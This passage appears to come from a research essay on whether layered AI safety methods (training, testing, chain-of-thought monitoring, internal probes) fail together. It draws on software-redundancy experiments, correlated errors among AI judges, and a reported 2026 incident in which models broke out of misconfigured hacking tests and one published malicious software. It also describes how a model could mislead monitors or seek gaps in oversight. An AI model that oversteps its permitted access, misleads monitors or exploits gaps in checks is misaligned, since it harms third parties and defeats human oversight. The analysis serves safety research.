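P(both fail) = E[θ₁] E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and zero if a case's difficulty for one method is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. It is negative if each method does well where the other does badly, and the pair then fails together less often than independent methods would.

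The chance that both methods fail together can depend heavily on how much their hard cases overlap. In the earlier example, each method fails at a rate of 0.82 on its own hard tenth of cases and 0.02 elsewhere. If the two hard tenths do not overlap, both methods fail with probability 0.0036, about a third of the 0.01 expected under independence. If half of each method's hard cases are also hard for the other, the probability is 0.036. With complete overlap, it is 0.068, as before.

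This last figure is the worst possible result for two methods with these failure rates, since the covariance of two equally variable quantities can't exceed their variance. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case in general, and the covariance is probably not negative in practice. A developer who deliberately chooses different methods can therefore expect some benefit, but has no grounds for assuming full independence, let alone anything better.

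Researchers can estimate the covariance if they have cases where they know the truth. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a ratio for when one AI model writes code and another checks it. The ratio is the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws, divided by the rate at which it misses flaws someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the two models share blind spots. In the examples above, dividing the joint failure rate by the rate predicted under independence gives a similar ratio, which is 6.8 when the hard cases coincide and 0.36 when they are separate.

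### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the answer most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

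Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, under instructions not to discuss the work with the others. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

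The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Given the individual failure rates, there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for these programs.

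About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Studying at the same university did not explain the overlap, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also hypothesise that compilers and tests mostly remove mistakes peculiar to one programmer, which would leave a higher proportion of shared faults.

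Algirdas Avižienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programmers had worked casually, that the problem was too small to allow diverse solutions and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment with six programs had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They added that the critics' long specification had dictated much of the design, which left less room for diversity.

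The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but later evidence supports its main point. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in it. The critics also objected that better methods would weaken the dependence, which remains possible. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment, and they limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

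Redundancy greatly reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on only about one case in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

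Such an error matters most when an engineer assumes independence to reduce testing. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on a barrier's failure rate. If two barriers were independent, 3,000 such tests of each would seem to support a joint failure rate of one in a million. Showing that rate directly would take 3 million tests of the pair without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at these very low failure rates. Checking it would require the millions of joint tests that the assumption was meant to avoid.

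### Repetitions with programs written by AI

Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two 2026 papers examine whether those versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. The researchers used 23 models in five coding tools to produce programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million cases.

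More than half of these programs (27) never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in every language and in programs from several tools.

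Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs under majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program.

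Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. Judging by the figures, about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, a program picked at random has a 38 per cent chance of being one of them, and a random group of three has a 31 per cent chance of containing at least two, in which case the vote gives the wrong answer.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Among programs that passed basic tests, a single program solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time. Majority voting raised this to 90 per cent with three programs and 91 per cent with five. They calculate that voting with three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain it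 would have given if the programs had failed independently, and voting with five achieved 44 per cent. When one model wrote all the programs, these shares were 27 and 24 per cent.

Changing the prompt barely affected which tests the programs failed, and changing the language had only a modest effect. Changing the model helped most, but different models still failed the same tests more often than they would by chance. The overlap also grew on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is discouraging because rare and difficult cases matter most for safety.

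Both papers have limits. Ron and colleagues used a single specification that has been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it in training. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and many of their models are small or old. But the results of both papers agree with the 1986 experiment in direction and roughly in size. Using different authors is a weak form of diversity, because every author attempts the same task in much the same way. These experiments do not show how strongly two methods would depend on each other if one ran a program and the other analysed its code.

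### Barriers, votes and pooled evidence

An engineer can combine several methods as barriers in series, as voters, or as evidence for a single decision, and dependence between the methods affects each arrangement differently.

With barriers in series, harm occurs only if all of them fail, so each barrier can be only modestly reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England when something goes wrong. Its original target was one failure in 10,000 demands, and the regulator accepted one in 1,000. This is far less strict than the standard for flight controls, because the software has to act only after other systems have failed. The formulas above for joint failure apply directly to barriers in series.

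Voting suits systems that must keep running, such as aircraft flight controls. It is more vulnerable to hard cases because a majority of the versions must be right. In the earlier example with failure rates of 0.82 and 0.02, three voting versions have a combined failure rate of 0.093, barely better than the 0.1 of a single version. With five versions the rate rises to 0.096, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on a case that most versions get wrong. Knight and Leveson mention a safer arrangement for systems that can stop. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. This protects against any fault that affects only one of the programs.

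A developer deciding whether to release an AI model usually has to combine evidence from several methods. Suppose one model in ten is flawed, and each method misses 10 per cent of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, one clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A second clean result lowers it to about 0.12 per cent if the methods are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is flawed, learning one result doesn't help us predict the other. If some flaws are hard for both methods to detect, as in the earlier example, the second clean result lowers the probability only to about 0.8 per cent.

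The developer also needs a rule for mixed results. The table below uses the same error rates and assumes three conditionally independent methods.

| Rule for stopping a release | Flawed models missed | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One method, used alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two raise an alarm | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three raise an alarm | 27.1% | 0.01% |

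Stopping a model when any method raises an alarm catches nearly every flawed model but also stops one sound model in seven. With ten methods, the rule would stop 40 per cent of sound models. The better rule again depends on how severe the failure would be. If one model in ten is flawed, stopping on any alarm is better than requiring two alarms only if missing a flawed model does more than about 45 times as much harm as stopping a sound one. If only one model in a hundred is flawed, the threshold rises to about 500 times. A catastrophic failure could easily do more harm than either threshold requires, but a minor fault would not.

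Dependence makes the strict rule less effective. If the three methods share hard cases, as in the earlier example, stopping on any alarm still misses 5.5 per cent of flawed models. The false-alarm rate stays at 14.3 per cent unless the false alarms overlap too. A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by investigating each alarm before cancelling anything. This works only if staff can tell false alarms from real ones and still take each alarm seriously after seeing many false ones.

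### Complexity and complacency

Some accident researchers doubt that extra layers make complex systems safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices add parts and connections, which can interact in ways that nobody foresees. The designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added a piece of metal late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 it came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

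In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan extended the objection to the people who run such systems. Guards or inspectors who know that others are also checking may check less carefully, and an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks. The first effect can cancel the benefit of a second check. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and begins to miss 32 per cent, together they will miss about 10 per cent, no better than one careful reviewer.

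Perrow's objection applies most strongly to devices that act on the system they protect, as the metal in the Fermi reactor did. A test on a separate copy of a model, or a probe that only records activations, has far fewer ways to cause an accident. But if the developer connects the probe to something that can interrupt the model, a false alarm could halt a task at a dangerous moment. Simplicity also helps. The last safeguard on the Goldsboro bomb was an ordinary switch, and it worked when other parts of the system had failed.

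Sagan's objection applies to any extra check, however simple, because it is about how people respond to feeling protected. An organisation can limit the problem by having reviewers record their conclusions before they see anyone else's. It can also occasionally plant known faults and measure whether each reviewer still catches as many as when working alone. Greater risk-taking is harder to control, because an organisation often adds protections so that it can do something more dangerous. A developer that gives a model wider access because it has passed three checks instead of one may offset all the safety that the two extra checks provided.

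## Which AI safety methods are likely to fail together

Several leading AI companies say they rely on defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse. How much protection their layers give depends on whether the same conditions would defeat them all. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to that question. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025, preprint; Dung and Mai, 2026, conference proceedings) compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, defined as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

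### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of these people with a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor.

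The other four are more varied. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a stronger system learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Representation engineering, which stands for interpretability in the analysis, finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alters the activations along those directions, which is called steering.

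The failure modes are general conditions that might affect many techniques:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers skip it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in their development to fake good aims, which researchers call deceptive alignment.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas (emergent misalignment).
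- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model generalises dangerously from its safety training, for instance by behaving well only in situations like those it trained on.

In the table of Dung and Mai's ratings, "yes" means the condition can defeat the technique. An asterisk marks a rating that another passage of their paper contradicts.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
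|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes* |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |

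The five conditions that can defeat RLHF can also defeat RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, which are vulnerable to collusion as well. Dung and Mai explain that the weaknesses overlap because all three techniques start with a model that has learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, then adjust it according to a judge's assessment of its outputs. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones, all three reward bad answers. They also give a model that fakes good aims the same rewards as a model that has them.

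Representation engineering does not need a judge, so it does not depend on judging being easier than doing. It could look for the recognisable patterns in a model's activations that accompany emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai also expect it to keep working on more capable models, because it targets the circuits that drive a behaviour. That seems optimistic, given how little of a large model's computation researchers can explain.

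The two conditions that can still defeat representation engineering, early deception and dangerous generalisation, can also defeat all three feedback techniques. In this analysis, interpretability's weaknesses differ from those of the feedback techniques, but they still include deception, the problem many people most want it to solve. Dung and Mai argue that a model that became deceptive before anyone applied the technique might be able to trick it. By their ratings, adding AI debate would address early deception and leave only dangerous generalisation, but they know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose system.

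The ratings are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory, and their paper is not always consistent. According to the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. They mark capability growth as unclear for Scientist AI, then later call it a failure mode. In their discussion, they write that early deception is the only failure mode of representation engineering, but their table and detailed analysis also include dangerous generalisation.

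A shared "yes" also doesn't show how often techniques would fail together, because the table would look the same whether a problem always defeated them or only sometimes did. Suppose early deception has a 5 per cent chance of arising. If it always defeated the three feedback techniques, all three would fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. If each technique had an independent 50 per cent chance of withstanding it, early deception would cause all three to fail only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

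Dung and Mai consider only techniques that shape a model. They leave out safety evaluations and monitoring, which they regard as promising further layers, so their paper does not compare testing with inspection. They also treat interpretability as a way to change a model rather than a way to judge whether it is safe.

### Training, testing, monitoring and inspection

The same approach can apply to the methods developers use for assurance, which include training, behavioural evaluation, internal inspection and chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads a model's reasoning text for signs of trouble. Nobody has measured how often all four methods fail together, so the entries below are judgements based on how each one works.

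| Condition | Training | Behavioural evaluation | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Internal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare input that the tests lack | fails | fails | can work if it runs during real use | can work if it runs during real use |
| A model that recognises tests | may fail | fails | works if the model mentions the test | may work |
| A model that conceals its aims | fails | fails | often fails | may work |
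| A flaw that nobody thought to look for | fails | usually fails | may work | probes fail, open-ended tools may work |
| Errors from shared training data | exposed if a model gives the feedback | exposed if a model grades | exposed if a model monitors | exposed if a model labels or explains |
| The same staff, deadline or test environment | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |

Rare inputs can defeat inspection as well as testing. A model produces activations only when it is run on an input, so inspectors who record activations only during the test suite will miss the same inputs that the tests miss. A probe or monitor that runs during real use will process the rare input when it arrives, although the probe may be unreliable on inputs unlike its training examples. Inspectors could in principle find a hidden trigger by analysing the weights alone, but current tools explain only part of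 a large model.

The methods differ more clearly when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Behavioural evaluation then fails, and training can become less effective if the model learns to behave well only on tasks that look like training. A monitor still works if the model mentions the test, and a probe may work even if the model doesn't mention it.

Concealment defeats more of the methods. A model that conceals its aims can still earn good rewards and pass its tests, and a simple deception may not appear in its reasoning text. Inspecting the model's internals does not depend on what it reveals in its outputs, which is the main reason to expect inspection to fail under different conditions from the other methods. This advantage shrinks if developers train the model against the inspection tool, because the model may learn to evade it.

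If nobody has thought of a flaw, nobody trains against it, writes a test scenario for it or builds a probe for it. Open-ended methods, such as reading transcripts without a checklist or looking through the features of a sparse autoencoder, have a better chance of finding it. But the researcher still has to recognise that it matters among thousands of other pages or features.

A team that works on several safety methods can introduce the same mistake into all of them. If the same few people write the training examples, the tests and the examples for a probe before the same deadline, a wrong idea of what deception looks like can affect all three. The developer would need people who work separately and start from different assumptions, because more varied algorithms would not help much.

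### When one model checks another

Language models now grade many tests, monitor other models' reasoning and label features, so an error they share could affect several methods at once. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used public collections of test results to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The figure was 97 per cent for two closely related Llama models, and above 99 per cent for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. These pairs are extreme, but agreement was substantial in general, and higher between accurate models and between models with shared characteristics.

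*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on legal questions and also found that they often made the same mistakes. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

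Correlation reduces the amount of information in a panel's verdict. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, a standard formula puts the number of independent judges that would give the same information at

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The limit is one divided by the correlation, so even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

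Different kinds of AI judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues (2025), as evidence that errors correlate across providers. In its own experiments, which compared language models with specialised models that score work against a rubric, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human raters whose scores were treated as correct sometimes disagreed with each other.

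The overlap in errors varies a lot between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs on a set of hard science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2 to 47 per cent. A low share can mean that one model is rarely wrong, so it is not always a sign of independence.

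These results suggest that when a developer uses one of its models to judge another from the same family, the judge may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. Using another company's model may help, but Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a panel of judges.

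However, most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Judging an agent's conduct is a different task, and a model reviewing an answer may catch a mistake it would have made when answering. It is still unclear how much two models' errors overlap in safety monitoring.

### One misconfiguration at four companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. All four companies had used tests from the same firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name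 with a real website.

OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account of its case. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Meta had also confirmed an incident, and quoted Irregular as calling the cases at the first three companies "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In September, Irregular confirmed that three breaches by Google's Gemini model had the same origin, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. OpenAI also reported unauthorised actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but those had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

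Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Both report that the models had internet access they were not supposed to have.

The four developers trained their models separately and employed different staff, but they shared a supplier, so they were not four independent checks on the safety of such tests. Within Anthropic, the false belief that the environment was sealed also weakened several layers of protection. The company switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, which testers usually do to measure a model's full ability but which is safe only in a sealed environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked the network connections or monitored the tests closely enough as they ran.

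The breaches were also hard to find afterwards. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Automatic monitors were little help, because they also flagged most of the attacks the models were supposed to carry out. Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours to run a round of tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and still missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August.

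In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment showing how the different methods performed on the same failures. The models had received their usual safety training, and the company's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe, because none combined a task that had no intended solution within its limits with mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated. Inspecting the models' activations during those tests would probably have missed the problem for the same reason.

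The models' reasoning text misled investigators at first. In July, Anthropic concluded from this text that the models believed they were in a simulation, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since withdrawn that explanation. In the case that worries the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

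Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, while the original had clearly made that judgement in about 1 per cent of its actions. All the copies had the same weights, so the difference must have come from the context, although the investigators had also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the original model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning persuaded it too. In this case, seeing the model's argument impaired the monitor more than sharing the model's weights would have.

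Behavioural experiments gave the clearest evidence. Anthropic strengthened the signs that the internet was real and replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, as it had before the change. It gave up its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous.

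Internal inspection supported the same conclusion but gave weaker evidence. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences to examine 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated. In 44 cases, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The company considers this inconclusive because such tools can invent things. It places more trust in the model's reasoning text and answers to questions, which researchers have more experience with. It also relied heavily on language models to classify the results of its experiments, so errors in their classifications could have affected several of its methods.

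### A model that looks for the gaps

Everything so far treats failures as chance events. Critics of this approach object that a capable model with bad aims would look for situations where all the checks fail. Even if such situations almost never arose by chance, the model could wait for one or create one.

In the earlier example, two methods each miss 82 per cent of their hard cases and 2 per cent of the rest. If their hard cases do not overlap, both methods fail on 0.36 per cent of random cases, and an adversary that always picks a case that is hard for one method gets past both 1.6 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.02). If one case in a million is hard for both, the average over random cases hardly changes, but an adversary that finds such a case gets past both 67 per cent of the time (0.82²).

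Defenders of layered protection are partly right that the model does not know every check, and developers can keep some secret. But developers also publish a good deal about their methods. Anthropic's assessment explains which tools the company used and where each is unreliable, and later models may learn from such documents. A model that helps write the company's software may also see some of the monitoring code. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding faults in the hidden checks.

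Using several checks also makes evasion harder, because the model must defeat all of them. This helps most against a model that has to act many times. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of making 20 attempts unnoticed is about 36 per cent. It helps less against a model that can do serious damage in a single act. The advantage also depends on someone responding to a single alarm, and on no single trick being able to defeat several checks.

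The breaches are only a partial test, because Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence. They do show that a model can mislead a monitor without trying to, because Mythos 5's reasoning was enough to mislead one. What the model said also depended somewhat on who it thought would read it. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when investigators told it that its answer would be private, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

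The same incident gives the reply some support. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of conduct and that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked it. So a persuasive account of a simulation would not have been enough to get past every layer. But the company ran these checks after it knew what had happened, and the model had not been trying to avoid them.

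The objection therefore means that researchers cannot multiply failure rates measured on accidental faults to estimate how often a model that is looking for gaps would get past every layer. Additional layers can still help, depending on what the model knows about them and how often it must act. Researchers could measure the effect of that knowledge with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They could train two to conceal the same flaw, describe the checks to only one, and compare how often each is caught.

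## When looking inside a model adds information

After testing a model's behaviour and reading its reasoning text, a developer can still learn from looking inside the model if this changes their estimate of something uncertain, such as whether the model has a hidden objective or what it will do on an untested input. An internal reading that only repeats what the earlier methods showed adds nothing. Information theory gives an exact measure of how much a reading adds to the existing evidence.

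### Measuring what a reading adds

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict *Y*, a yes-or-no fact such as whether a model will carry out a new request *X*. The evaluator already has *D*, a transcript of earlier queries and the model's responses, and *V*, the model's own explanation of how it decides. An interpretability tool then supplies an internal reading, *W*. The added information is the conditional mutual information

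*I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *D*, *V*, *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *D*, *V*, *X*, *W*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the evaluator is certain of the answer and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when yes and no are equally likely. The formula gives how much, on average, *W* reduces the uncertainty of an evaluator who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*.

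Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much this information can improve predictions. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence in brackets, together with the new input *X*. Their Proposition 2.1 states that

0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half the added information. If *W* adds 0.02 units of information about *Y*, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If it adds 0.0002 units, the gain is at most one point, and if it adds none, the gain is zero.

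A predictor can always ignore *W*, so the best possible accuracy never falls. The best predictor guesses whichever answer is more likely, so *W* can help only by changing the probability of *Y*. Pinsker's inequality limits this change to the square root of half the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of this divergence over all readings is the mutual information. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, which proves the bound.

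The bound is an upper limit, and it is loose when *W* carries a lot of information. At the maximum of 0.69, it allows a gain of 59 points, but the actual gain can't exceed 50 because guessing the likelier answer is already right at least half the time.

The proposition also describes ideal predictors, who make perfect use of their evidence. Real investigators don't, so a tool can help them without adding information in this sense, perhaps by pointing them to something they overlooked in the transcript. It can also mislead them. Zhong and colleagues warn of an "elicitation confounder", where a tool seems to reveal something internal but good questioning would have produced the same answer. To control for it, they trained 720 small models on known decision rules and varied whether the models explained those rules truthfully. The best internal tools did better than asking the models only when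 the explanations were missing or false.

Looking inside a model usually adds less information as behavioural testing improves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on an input and observe the output without interpreting the model's internals. Inspection can therefore add information about behaviour only when the evaluator can't run the case that matters, either because nobody knows which input causes the failure or because the model would recognise the attempt as a test.

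### A probe after a passed test

The proof requires only that *Y* have two possible values, so the same bound applies when *Y* is whether a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that 5 per cent of models have one, and that 95 per cent of these flawed models and 99 per cent of sound models pass the developer's behavioural tests. Of 10,000 models, 475 flawed and 9,405 sound ones would pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 5 to 4.8 per cent.

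The developer then applies a probe that detects 70 per cent of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound ones. If the probe raises no alarm, the probability of a hidden objective falls to 1.6 per cent. If it raises an alarm, the probability increases to 41 per cent, because the alarms come from about 333 flawed models and 470 sound ones.

This calculation assumes that the probe works equally well on flawed models that pass the tests and flawed models that fail them. But a model that can conceal its objective from testers may also be harder for the probe to detect. If the probe detects only 20 per cent of the flawed models that pass, a negative result lowers the probability from 4.8 to just 4.1 per cent.

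| Probe result | Probability of a hidden objective if the probe detects 70% | Probability if it detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Fires | 41% | 17% |

The added information falls by about 90%, from 0.063 to 0.006 units. An evaluator who measured the probe only on flawed models that failed the tests would not notice the difference.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the probe's value here. Even when the better probe raises an alarm, the model is more likely to be sound than flawed, so the best guess is always "sound" and would be right equally often without the probe. But a developer can have good reason to stop a model that is probably sound. Stopping every model that sets off the better probe would catch 333 flawed models and stop 470 sound ones, which is worthwhile if releasing a flawed model does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as stopping a sound one.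 With the weaker probe, which catches only 95 flawed models, the threshold is about 5 times. When failure could be catastrophic, even the weaker probe could be worth using for its alarms, although the lack of an alarm gives almost no reassurance.

### Where behaviour leaves questions open

Inspection adds more when different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. A high score could therefore come from comparing the sentences or from a shortcut based on the wording of one. A later study found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the available shortcut.

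Lee and colleagues argue that a trustworthy internal method could settle such questions directly. But researchers discovered this shortcut with a behavioural test, by hiding one of the sentences. Looking inside a model adds less when someone can think of a test that separates two mechanisms and the model behaves as it normally would during that test.

The value of inspection also depends on how truthful a model's explanations are. An evaluator can often predict a model's next decision if the model correctly reports which facts it based an earlier one on. But an evaluator who believes a false report may predict worse than one who never asked for an explanation. Inspection is then useful both as another source of evidence and as a check on the explanation.

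An internal finding can also suggest how a model will behave in untested conditions. Lee and colleagues imagine researchers who have never heard of gender bias in machine translation. If they found that a model's representations of profession and gender overlapped, they could predict that it would mistranslate sentences about female doctors, even if they had never seen such a sentence in its data. They could then write such sentences and confirm the prediction with a behavioural test, which they would not have thought to run without inspecting the model.

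Amodei hopes for something similar with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers currently discover each jailbreak by trying it. He suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that testers can't run enough cases to see one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) at the Alignment Research Center studied whether a model's internals can help in that situation. In the task, which they call low-probability estimation, a researcher specifies a distribution of inputs and a property of the output, then estimates how often that property occurs.

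The experiments used small language models and a simple stand-in for a failure, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was one particular token. The true probabilities of these events ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs on random inputs, even the most common of these events would occur less than once on average.

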